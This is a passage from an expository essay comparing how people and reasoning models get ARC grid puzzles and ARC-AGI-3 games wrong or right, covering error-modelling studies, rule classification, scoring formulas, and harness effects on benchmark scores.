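The researchers then gave a language model the puzzle, the correct program and one person's wrong grid, and asked it to change a few lines so that the program would produce that grid. For puzzle b230c067, it might replace the operation that finds the least common shape with one that finds the rightmost. Software made the changes, deleted any lines that no longer affected the result, and ran the new program on the test input. The researchers kept the program only if its output matched the person's grid or, for larger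 grids, differed from it by at most two cells. The model had 15 tries at each wrong grid, five with a limit of two changed lines, five with a limit of four and five with a limit of eight.

The researchers set aside the 18% of wrong answers that probably didn't come from a rule, such as blank grids, copies of a grid already on the screen, and apparent slips of the mouse. They also left out errors on 31 evaluation puzzles for which they had no correct program to start from. Of the remaining 7,402 wrong answers, the method found a matching program for 49.1%. The closest match usually differed from the correct program in about three lines. For comparison, they tried every possible change to a single line of the training programs. This produced more than 16 million candidates but matched 25.8% of the training-set errors, about half as many as the language model did.

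A program that matches a person's answer may not be the rule the person used. For a typical wrong grid, the method found two different programs that fit. The researchers tested this by planting 148 errors in correct programs and running the method on the resulting grids. When allowed to change up to three lines, the method found a match for all but one of the grids, but it recovered the exact planted program only about two-thirds of the time. The other matches were different programs that produced the same wrong grid.

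### What the errors have in common

The matching programs tended to be shorter than the correct ones. In puzzle 94133066, the input contains a framed pattern with coloured cells scattered around it. The solver has to find which of the pattern's eight rotations and reflections agrees with the scattered cells. Two of the most common wrong answers match programs that skip this search. One program always reflects the pattern and the other always gives it a half turn, so neither needs fourteen of the lines in the correct program.

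The method itself causes some of the shortening, because its edits replace lines but never add them, and the software deletes unused lines. To measure this bias, LeGris and colleagues had the language model edit the same programs so that they still gave the correct answer.

| Puzzles | Programs for wrong answers | Programs for correct answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 19.1% shorter | 5.2% shorter | 13.9 points |
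| Evaluation set | 24.3% shorter | 2.7% shorter | 21.5 points |

The researchers take the difference as evidence that people simplify. The difference probably overstates how much they do, because only an edit that makes the answer wrong can remove a step that matters. Even random changes to a program might therefore shorten it more than the control edits did, since those kept the answer right. A stricter control would use wrong grids that no person had produced.

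The programs also shrank more when the correct program was longer. The predicted reduction was 5.8% when the correct program had seven lines and 15.7% when it had 28. The researchers suggest that people may take more shortcuts when the intended rule is harder to find, but one edit to a long program can also leave more lines unused.

Since each match is a program, the researchers could run it on the demonstrations as well as the test input.

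| Demonstrations the program reproduces | Share of modelled errors |
|---|---|
| None | 77.4% |
| Some but not all (partial match) | 20.9% |
| All (alternative rule) | 1.7% |

Alternative rules that fit the demonstrations are rare here, so most of these people could in principle have found their mistake by checking. The LessWrong author's mistake with the colour key seems to be unusual, because checking would not have revealed it.

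A language model also sorted the training-set programs by type of mistake.

| Type of mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right operation, wrong feature | 45.2% | Turns the rightmost shape red instead of the least common |
| Missing steps | 11.9% | Makes four copies of a grid but doesn't rotate them |
| Wrong transformation of the right parts | 10.8% | Reflects the copies instead of rotating them |
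| Four rarer types | About 10% | Applies the rule to only part of the grid |
| No recognisable type | 22.3% | |

The labels are rough, since the whole procedure labeled at most 76% of the planted errors correctly. But the first type is so far ahead of the others that it would probably still lead with better labels. In errors of that type, the person seems to have understood most of the puzzle and got one detail wrong, which is when refining a rule works best. However, the method only looks for programs close to the correct one, so it was bound to find mostly near misses. Some of the unmatched half of the errors may come from people who were much further from the rule or had no rule.

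### Good enough, or simple examples first?

LeGris and colleagues suggest that many people were satisficing, Herbert Simon's term from the 1950s for accepting the first option that seems good enough instead of looking for the best one. On b230c067, a person who satisfices thinks of "rightmost", sees that it works on the first two demonstrations, and starts drawing.

The order of the demonstrations offers some support. Among the partial matches, 35.8% reproduced only the first demonstration or an unbroken run starting with it, while 16.4% reproduced only the last or a run ending with it. With three demonstrations, each group can arise in two ways, so chance alone would make them about equal. An exact Bayesian solver would ignore the order. Forgetting is an unlikely cause, because all the demonstrations stay on the screen. People would produce this pattern if they worked through the demonstrations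 in order and stopped early.

The researchers also give a rival explanation. Designers may tend to put a simple example first and save the complication for later. A rule that overlooks the complication would then fit the early demonstrations, even if the person had studied all of them equally. Shuffling the demonstrations would help show which explanation is right, because people who stop early should find rules that fit whichever demonstrations they see first.

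Partial matches make up only about a tenth of the wrong answers the researchers tried to model. They found a matching program for 49.1% of those answers, and 20.9% of these matches were partial. Far more errors match programs that reproduce none of the demonstrations. A person who had carefully checked such a rule against even one demonstration would have rejected it.

Some of these people may still have accepted a rule as "good enough" if they were judging by general appearance. In puzzle 7fe24cdd, the output consists of four copies of the input, each turned a further 90 degrees clockwise. One common wrong answer has four copies that all face the same way. Copying the input without turning it always gets the output's size and top left quarter right, but it reproduces a demonstration exactly only if the input looks the same after a quarter turn. The finished grid would look the same whether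 a person accepted this rule as close enough or noticed the rotations, failed to work them out and submitted what they had.

### Errors by reasoning models

The researchers applied the same method to two open reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, and ran GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of effort. Each model answered every training puzzle ten times. The table compares them with people on the same 400 puzzles. "Extra shortening" is the difference between programs for wrong and correct answers, and the last two columns are shares of the partial matches.

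| Solver | Right on one attempt | Extra shortening | Fits some demonstrations | Fits all | Only the first ones | Only the last ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59.9% | 13.9 points | 22.1% | 1.8% | 41.0% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 14.7 points | 33.6% | 7.3% | 28.7% | 27.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 15.3 points | 33.0% | 6.7% | 41.3% | 19.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 21.1 points | 19.6% | 1.8% | 40.1% | 25.4% |
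| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 24.5 points | 14.7% | 1.1% | 37.6% | 26.2% |

The models also simplified, but less when they were stronger or worked for longer. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because a weak solver also fails on easy puzzles that a strong one gets right. LeGris and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on 56 puzzles where people and every model had made errors, and the order stayed the same. The programs for GPT-OSS were 29.3% shorter than the controls at low effort, 23.3% shorter at medium and 18.6% shorter at high, and those for Qwen were 11.9% shorter.

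This is better evidence for simplification than the human figures alone. All of these programs give wrong answers, so the weakness of the control can't explain why some are shorter than others. GPT-OSS is the same network at every level of effort, so the extra working must account for the change. When it had more room to search, its wrong rules kept more of the intended rule and fitted more of the demonstrations. The researchers think limits on search have the same effect on people. A direct test would need to vary how much time or incentive people had to keep searching.

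For the two strongest configurations, about 7% of the modelled errors came from rules that fit every demonstration but differed from the designer's. As solvers improve, such rules may cause a larger share of the remaining errors, and further checking against the demonstrations can't correct these errors.

GPT-OSS's partial matches also favoured the first demonstrations at all three levels of effort, and at high effort they did so about as strongly as people's. A language model takes in every demonstration before it starts to write, so GPT-OSS can't have stopped looking after the second. That fits the idea that designers put simple examples first, although the model could still have checked its rule against only some of the demonstrations. The question remains open because Qwen showed almost no preference, and on the 56 shared puzzles only GPT-OSS at high effort clearly favoured the first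 demonstrations.

Choosing the wrong feature was also the models' most common mistake, and it made up a larger share of the stronger models' errors. On the shared puzzles, it accounted for 42.6% of GPT-OSS's modelled errors at low effort and 63.7% of Qwen's.

The researchers then trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors, using how many times each operation appeared in a wrong program compared with the correct one. Given one human error and one machine error on the same puzzle, the classifiers identified which was which 65% to 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing. For Qwen's errors alone, the figure was 58% to 61%, which is not reliably better than guessing. Machine errors more often involved extra arithmetic, such as doubling a number, and human errors more often left out a single drawing or colouring step. Counting operations is a crude way to describe a program,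 so a better description might reveal differences these classifiers missed.

The method has other limits that affect both people and machines. It can't add lines, so it will tend to miss rules more complicated than the intended one. Its measure of length depends on how someone happened to write the correct program, and on a language that Hodel designed for solving puzzles rather than describing thought. Google's Gemini models proposed all the edits and sorted all the mistakes, so their tendencies may have shaped the results.

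### Which puzzles are hard

People and models make similar kinds of mistakes, but mostly on different puzzles. LeGris and colleagues ranked the 400 training puzzles by how often people solved them and by how often each model did. The rank correlation between people and each model was 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between models. Few people tried each puzzle, so the human ranking is noisy, which lowers its correlation with any other ranking.

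Agreement can be much closer on other material. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compares people and models on 160 problems that involve finding the best explanation for something. The correlation between human and model accuracy was 0.67. People were right 49% of the time on problems that at least three-quarters of the models failed, and 85% of the time on problems that at least three-quarters solved. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) reports the opposite for questions that are easy for people. Across 19 types of question, the ones people found harder tended to be easier for models, with a correlation of −0.64. But the questions came from a pool that people had written to make models fail, which probably contributed to the negative correlation.

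In grid puzzles, part of the disagreement may come from producing the answer rather than finding the rule. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compared people with OpenAI's o3 on ConceptARC, which groups its puzzles by concept. o3 did better than people on puzzles about counting (80% right against 61%) but worse on puzzles about cleaning up a grid (47% against 89%). The counting puzzles usually have very small outputs, while the cleaning puzzles require a model to write out the whole grid without the stray cells. People can copy the input and change a few cells, which may be why larger grids were no harder for the people in CogARC.

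### The rules behind right answers

Beger and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether models that give the right grid have found the intended rule. They gave o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 one attempt at each of the 480 ConceptARC test inputs, 30 for each of 16 concepts. For each input, the models had to state the rule in words and give the output grid. Beger and colleagues compared these rules with ones that people had written in the original ConceptARC study, where human accuracy was 73%.

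The researchers classified the rules by hand. An "intended" rule captures the designer's idea. An "unintended" rule works on all the demonstrations but relies on a different idea, and an "incorrect" rule fails on at least one demonstration. In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects, and one person wrote exactly that. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties using each colour's number, and remove the first two. This worked on every demonstration but gave the wrong answer on the test. The rule from o3, to remove all the smallest objects, didn't fit the demonstrations.

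The table shows the rules that accompanied correct grids. The models received the puzzles as text and could run Python code.

| Solver | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The models more often described the puzzles with words such as "cell", "row" and "value", while people more often used "shape", "square" and "line".

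The human figure is uncertain because the researchers couldn't classify nearly a fifth of people's rules, which were missing or unclear. If those people had found the intended rule as often as the others did, the figure would rise only to about 9%. If none of them had, it would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, because people often write vaguely about things they understand, but the true gap could still be well below 20 points.

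The classification seems fairly reliable. Four members of the team independently classified a sample of 192 rules, and any two of them agreed 85% of the time on average. The stated rules also matched the models' grids in more than 90% of cases, so the models had not simply attached unrelated explanations. But when the researchers ran a sample of puzzles three times, each model's rule fell into the same category every time in only a little over half of the cases, so the overall percentages are more informative than any single example.

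An unintended rule is not, strictly speaking, a mistake, because no demonstration contradicts it, and Beger and colleagues do not call such rules incorrect. In one puzzle, the solver has to find the shape at the bottom of a pile of overlapping shapes. Claude's rule was to choose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. A covered shape has fewer visible cells, so this rule worked on the demonstrations and on all of the puzzle's test inputs.

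Unintended rules led to correct answers less often. By our calculation from the published percentages, o3 stated an intended rule for about 275 of the test inputs and got 96% of those right. It stated an unintended rule for about 137 and got 55% right. We would expect this difference if rules that fit the demonstrations by coincidence often fail on a new grid, though the puzzles in the second group may also have been harder in other ways.

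More than half of o3's wrong grids came with a rule that fit every demonstration. In the study by LeGris and colleagues, only about 7% of Qwen's modelled errors came with such a rule. The studies used different models and puzzles, which may explain part of the gap, but the program-editing method is also badly suited to finding a rule like Gemini's, which adds sorting and tie-breaking to a simple instruction. The method may therefore make machine errors look simpler, and more like human errors, than they are.

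### Pictures and numbers

People saw coloured pictures, while the models received rows of digits. The digits only label the colours, but they also have an order and can be odd or even. In one puzzle about shapes above and below each other, o3's rule relied on "the largest non-zero colour", which happened to work because the designer had given the relevant colour a higher number each time. For a solver that receives digits, "largest number" is a short description, much as "topmost shape" is for a person. People might use the same shortcuts if they saw digits, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that earlier claims about humanlike reasoning relied on scores from this same text format.

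They did test how much the digits matter to a newer model, GPT-5.2, by replacing them with symbols such as "!" and "?" and leaving the puzzles otherwise unchanged. The model's average score over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The model may have lost numerical shortcuts, or it may have had less training on grids made of symbols.

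Giving the models pictures did not remove the problem, because in 2025 they could barely read them. Without Python, o3 got 77.1% right from text and 5.6% from images. With Python, it could use image-processing software to find the cells, which helped a great deal. The table gives the results with Python for all three models.

| Model | Right grid from text | Right grid from images | Intended rule from images |
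|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. They often got the grid's size wrong, put objects slightly out of place or mixed up colours. For example, a model could identify that the top and bottom objects disappeared but fail to draw what was left. The models' scores therefore understated how often they found the intended rule when the puzzles were images, though they overstated it when the puzzles were text.

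The image results are also the best available check on whether the digits caused the unintended rules. When o3 worked from images, 30% of its correct grids still came with an unintended or incorrect rule, about the same as with text, which suggests that the text format isn't the whole explanation. But o3 may have used Python to turn the images back into numbers, so it may still have been working from digits.

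The strongest models now read simple grids well. In *Lost in the Grid*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave models the same boards as images and as text in Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto targets. Playing a few moves at a time, GPT-6.1 solved 81.3% of the levels from images and 85.3% from text, and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 87.1% and 84.0%. A small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, still read images poorly, solving 5.8% of the levels from images and 32.4% from text. It had trouble counting rows and columns. It gave the right position for a marked cell in 23% of images, and in 75% when the researchers printed coordinates along the edges. Sokoban players know the rules from the start, so these results show only that the best models can read a grid. Researchers could now repeat the ConceptARC comparison with people and models both looking at pictures.

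### Newer models

Two studies from 2026 tested newer models on related questions, but neither repeated the classification of rules by hand. The first, *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), tested open models on the original ConceptARC and on 1,600 new puzzles about the same 16 concepts. Qwen3.5-27B got 86.7% right on the original set, well above the human average of 73%, but only 63.5% on the new set, which the researchers had judged to be no harder. The original puzzles have been public since 2023, so the model may have seen them in training.

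Each new puzzle has ten test inputs, so a rule that works only sometimes is less likely to solve it. Qwen got at least one input right on 93% of the puzzles but all ten on only 23%. It could have used unintended rules or applied the right rule inconsistently. A solver who knew the rule and applied it correctly nine times out of ten would get all ten inputs right only about 35% of the time. Human scores on the same inputs would show how much of this inconsistency is specific to machines.

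Vision ARC, a small network that learns a code for each puzzle, did poorly partly because it had only three demonstrations of each. With three, it got all ten inputs right on 2% of the puzzles. When Mondorf and colleagues trained it on 24 demonstrations of each puzzle, it got all ten right on 58%. The extra demonstrations probably ruled out many rules that fitted the first three.

To look for shared concepts inside the models, the researchers also recorded Qwen's internal activity after it had read each puzzle's demonstrations, and measured which puzzles produced similar activity. At the point in the network where the pattern was clearest, two puzzles that used the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced more similar activity than two that used different operations in 73% of comparisons. Chance would give 50%. For puzzles that shared one of ConceptARC's concepts,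 such as "inside and outside", the figure at that point was 64.5%. Matching the puzzles for visual features such as size and colour hardly changed the 73% figure.

Qwen therefore seems to group puzzles more by what happens to the objects than by how the solver picks them out. In b230c067, for example, the operation is recolouring, and the solver picks out the least common shape. People and models both go wrong most often by choosing the wrong feature, so it would be useful to know whether people group puzzles the same way. These measurements don't show whether Qwen uses the groupings when it works out an answer. To find out, researchers would have to alter Qwen's internal activity and see whether the answer changed.

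The second study, *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. Besides producing the output grid, the models had to write each puzzle's rule as a program, judge whether new pairs of grids followed it, invent a pair that did, repair a faulty pair, and work back from an output to a possible input. They got 63% to 89% of the ordinary test grids right but passed all five of the other tasks on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. Some drop is unavoidable because a model that fails any one of the five tasks doesn't pass the puzzle.

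The models' inconsistency is more informative. Sometimes a model wrote a program that solved the demonstrations and the test but got another task on the same puzzle wrong. In 79% of these cases, the wrong answer conflicted with the model's own program. The models did each task in a separate conversation, so they may have worked out a different rule the second time, or found the same one and misapplied it. A person who has understood a rule would presumably be more consistent, but Beger, Yi and Mitchell didn't give people the same tasks.

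Some of the faulty pairs used to test the models contained people's wrong answers from H-ARC, and others came from damaged programs, changed colours or mismatched grids. GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude accepted the human errors more often than any other kind, at rates of 8%, 16% and 21%. On 50 new puzzles, where the human errors came from the research team, all five models again accepted those errors most often, at rates between 47% and 71%. Some were probably hard to spot because only a few cells were wrong. Some may also have been hard to reject because the grid followed a plausible rule, such as "rightmost", which would fit the evidence that many human errors are only a few edits away from the correct program.

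## What changes when the solver must gather its own evidence?

In a grid puzzle, the designer supplies the demonstrations. The students in Wason's 2-4-6 task wrote their own triples, so they had to choose what to test as well as work out the rule. A test is useful if the remaining hypotheses predict different results, because any result will then count against some of them.

Suppose a student is considering three rules that fit 2, 4, 6. She gives "up in twos" a probability of 1/2, and "increasing numbers" and "three even numbers" 1/4 each. Her uncertainty, measured in bits of entropy, is

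H = −Σ P(h) log₂ P(h) = 1.5

The expected information gain of a test is the amount by which she expects the answer to reduce her uncertainty:

EIG = H − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

| Triple | Up in twos | Increasing | Three even numbers | Chance of "yes" | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 10 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 bits |
| 1 3 5 | Yes | Yes | No | 3/4 | 0.81 bits |
| 2 4 7 | No | Yes | No | 1/4 | 0.81 bits |
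| 2 4 8 | No | Yes | Yes | 1/2 | 1 bit |

The best of these is 2, 4, 8. A "no" leaves only "up in twos", while a "yes" leaves the other two rules at even odds, or 1 bit of uncertainty. The two answers are equally likely, so she expects to have half a bit left and to gain 1 bit, the most a yes-or-no answer can give on average. She would learn nothing from testing 8, 10, 12, although Wason's students often wrote triples like it.

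The calculation covers only the rules the student has thought of. If she considers only "up in twos", she would expect to learn nothing from any triple, so she would have no reason to prefer 2, 4, 8 to 8, 10, 12. To choose a good test, she needs a second possible rule in mind, and many of Wason's students seem not to have had one.

### Games without instructions

The games in ARC-AGI-3 come with no stated rules or goal, so solvers must gather their own evidence. Each game has at least six levels. The player sees a coloured grid, makes one move, and sees the new grid before moving again. A move can be pressing one of up to five keys, clicking a cell or undoing the last move. The models' instructions begin, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

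Each move gives the player a demonstration of its own making. The input is the current grid sₜ together with the move aₜ, and the output is the next grid. A hypothesis f about how the game works reproduces that demonstration when

f(sₜ, aₜ) = sₜ₊₁

Some games also track things the grid doesn't show, and f then has to include them. The goal is harder to learn than the controls, because players get clear evidence about it only when they complete a level.

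Moves also have consequences, unlike the triples in Wason's task. The test a player wants to run may be several moves away, and the player may lose a life trying it. A less informative move can be the better choice if it also brings the player closer to a likely goal.

The designers help players by making the first level of each game an easy introduction to the controls. Later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers also tried to keep players from reusing the solution to one game in another. They took it as a sign that two games were too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs joined together. To discourage blind guessing, they required that a player making random moves complete a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, though they allowed some lucky wins on first levels.

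### Counting moves

The score, called action efficiency, compares the number of moves a solver makes with the number people make, counting only moves that affect the game. A model can reason for an hour or run thousands of lines of code between moves without lowering its score, so the scoring rewards solvers that learn as much as possible from each observation.

If people's baseline for a level is h moves and the solver completes it in a moves, the level score is

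S = min(1.15, h/a)²

With a baseline of 10 moves, a solver scores 100% if it takes 10 moves and 25% if it takes 20. Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for wasted moves. Official runs stop a model once it has used five times the human baseline, so a level completed just within the limit scores 4%. The 1.15 cap limits the reward for finding an exploit. The accompanying text gives 115% as the highest possible level score, although the formula as printed allows 1.15², or about 132%.

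Later levels carry more weight. In a game with n levels of which the solver completes the first k, the game score is

E = min[(1 + … + k), (1·S₁ + … + n·Sₙ)] / (1 + … + n)

Unfinished levels score zero. The first term stops a solver from making up for them with very efficient play on the other levels. In a five-level game, a solver that matches the baseline on three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. One that completes all five levels but takes twice as many moves as people scores 25%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

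### How people played

To set the human baseline, the ARC Prize Foundation tested members of the public in 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458. Participants had one attempt at each game, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

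The Foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people completed each game. Individual players often failed. Across the 25 public games, people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. The hidden games are harder. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the public records that the average tester would have scored 48%.

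The baseline for each level was originally the move count of the second-best player. In at least one level, however, an early choice made without enough information could rule out the shortest route, so the baseline partly measured luck. The Foundation therefore switched to the median player's move count and raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%, so that a player could make up for one poor level. Together the changes raised both human and AI scores by about half a percentage point.

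The median covers only people who completed the level, so the baseline excludes those who got stuck. On the last levels of hard games, it also comes from very few people. For example, two players finished sp80, and under the Foundation's rule for even numbers, the slower one sets the baseline for its final level.

People also had little reason to save moves. The Foundation paid them a fixed fee plus $5 for each game they completed, so they lost almost nothing by trying a key to see what happened.

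### From under 1% to 100%

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private games. The table tracks the best score from then on, with figures from *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's *Results*, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal's account of the Foundation's results of 4 December. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, while a provider adapter uses features that the model's developer built for long conversations.

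| Released or tested | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | not given |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | not given |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | not given |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

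ARC Prize lists the 97.72% score for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the harness. The score is far above the model's standard score, so it presumably comes from an adapter.

In a run that scored 98.6% with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The switch to a median baseline can't easily explain a margin this large, but part of it may be because people used moves freely. ARC Prize reports that leading models that work out a game's mechanics generally play about as efficiently as people. The Foundation had expected people to keep their lead in action efficiency even after models learned to finish the games.

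Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games, while the Foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

A model can do well on ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles, where the examples are given, and still score very low on ARC-AGI-3's games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small have similar scores on ARC-AGI-2, at 83.9% and 81.7%, but they score 72.44% and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Different harnesses could explain some of the gap on ARC-AGI-3.

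Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the Kaggle contest for ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, and that the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

### Remembering why a test was made

In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on the games. The model reasons privately before each move, and the official harness discarded this reasoning afterward. The model could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. For example, it might know that it had pressed a key and that an object had turned, but not which two hypotheses the key press was meant to distinguish.

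The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A single grid has 4,096 cells, so the conversation could hold only about 42 grids, even at one character per cell. After that, the model would start to lose the results of its first experiments, which often showed what the keys do.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning. The other, compaction, summarises an overlong conversation instead of cutting off the beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI reports only the combined result, so it isn't clear how much each setting contributed.

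OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the Foundation's later tests of GPT-6 Astra found an even larger effect. The table shows some of those results by how much reasoning the testers asked for.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning made almost no difference with the adapter but a large difference in the standard harness, where Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model with no private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the standard harness lets it carry forward.

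The Foundation now reports both results because they measure different things. With the standard harness, all models play under the same conditions, and each one chooses what to write down for later. The Foundation thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter result shows how well a model plays with the memory its developer designed for it.

The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human testers, though they had no notepad, could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. The standard harness is safer for comparing one model with another, provided it treats them equally, which is disputed for the July scores. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the dispute is over whether the Foundation tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Claude's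 interface already had.

Comparing scores across the two harnesses is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many news reports, including the site's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. In the standard harness, where Sol scored 7.8%, Astra scored 62.7%.

The Foundation is much more wary of harnesses that contain strategies for particular games. It had researchers build harnesses around three public games and then tested those harnesses on the others. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35. Its builders had supplied some of the understanding, and that understanding didn't carry over to every new game.

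### Making a rule explain the past

The most successful systems write down what they have learned in a precise form. Astra invented its own shorthand. In a game with extending arms, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of the parts to move. Other notes recorded the position of each control and which way the player was facing. Such notes are short and specify exactly what the model expects to happen, so it can easily see when a prediction fails. Claude Opus 5 had done something similar in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes it translating games into algebra and working out equations for reflections.

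Other developers build the checking into the harness. Ryan Brown's Retrodict, listed on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, records every grid the player sees. Before the agent can use a move on a hypothesis about the rules, the hypothesis must "retrodict" the record, or reproduce what has already happened. After 50 recorded moves, the agent can check a hypothesis against 50 demonstrations, and reject it if it fails, without using another move.

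*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes Schema, a harness that has the model write the game's mechanics as a program. The model tests the program against the record, then uses it to plan ahead. When a real move gives an unexpected result, the model revises both the program and the plan. OPINE-World uses two agents, one that plays the game and another that rewrites a copy of it and looks for cases the copy gets wrong, much as in counterexample-guided synthesis.

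| System | Score on the public games | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tycho | 100.0% | $2,986 |
| Retrodict | 99.9% | $654 |
| baseline1 | 99.0% | $400 |
| OPINE-World | 78.4% | $1,040 |

All four build or test explicit rules in some form. Developers reported these scores in July, when the best official score was still 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol gives the clearest comparison because it played the same public games in several setups. It scored 13.3% in the official harness, 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings and 95.35% with Schema.

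These scores are higher than the systems would get on unfamiliar games, because their developers could study the public set. Zeng and colleagues also replayed any game with a score below 80, using a stronger model or setting, and kept the better result. The human testers had only one attempt.

Frieder's contest entry is better evidence, because its agent played games the developer hadn't seen. The agent tests a hypothesis with a short series of moves, then files the result under confirmed rules or ruled-out hypotheses. It also saves scripts it may reuse. These files remain available after the conversation outgrows the model's context window. The agent scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, using an open model on a single graphics processor for nine hours.

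Some of Wason's students reworded rules that had been rejected, and a list of ruled-out hypotheses would have helped them. The errors that LeGris and colleagues modelled suggest that some people also skip checking a rule against what they have already seen, a check that Retrodict requires.

### Winning with the wrong rule

Earlier models made mistakes more like those seen in the human experiments. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* draws on 160 recordings, which the ARC Prize Foundation reviewed with AI coding tools before having a person check the findings. Both models had scored below 0.5% on the semi-private games.

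Most often, a model worked out what a key did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and then dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the container by its fourth move and the key that applied the paint by its sixth. It never worked out how to use the two keys together, and it scored zero.

The models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, even though the designers had deliberately avoided such games. They guessed the rules of the whole game from a resemblance in one part of the screen, then spent their moves testing things that only made sense in the familiar game. In Bayesian terms, they gave too much prior probability to games in their training data.

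Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 failed in opposite ways. Opus tended to settle on one theory and act on it confidently. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities and was more likely to mention the right one, but it kept returning to the others. In ar25, where objects move as mirror images, it named the mirror effect, then considered Tetris, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. It had the competing ideas that a good test requires, but didn't use its moves to choose between them. The comparison is a little uneven, because the Foundation had to run GPT-5.5 in a special mode to get it to describe its thinking.

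In ka59, Opus completed the first level in 37 moves using the mistaken hypothesis that a click teleported its character. The level could be won despite this error, and Opus treated the win as confirmation, as Wason's students did when 8, 10, 12 got a "yes". The second level required pushing shapes into matching places, but Opus kept clicking on the targets to try to fill them.

Checking the theory against the record might not have exposed the mistake. If clicking had the expected effect everywhere Opus had tried it, the false rule would have matched every recorded move. Opus needed a click that would have a different result under the real mechanic than under the teleporting rule, and it had no reason to look for one as long as it treated its theory as settled.

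## What does a score on these puzzles measure?

A benchmark score is the share of puzzles that a solver got right. Chollet designed the puzzles to reveal how efficiently a solver turns what it knows and sees into a new skill. A solver can score well for other reasons, so a high score alone does not show that it learns efficiently.

### Chollet's definition

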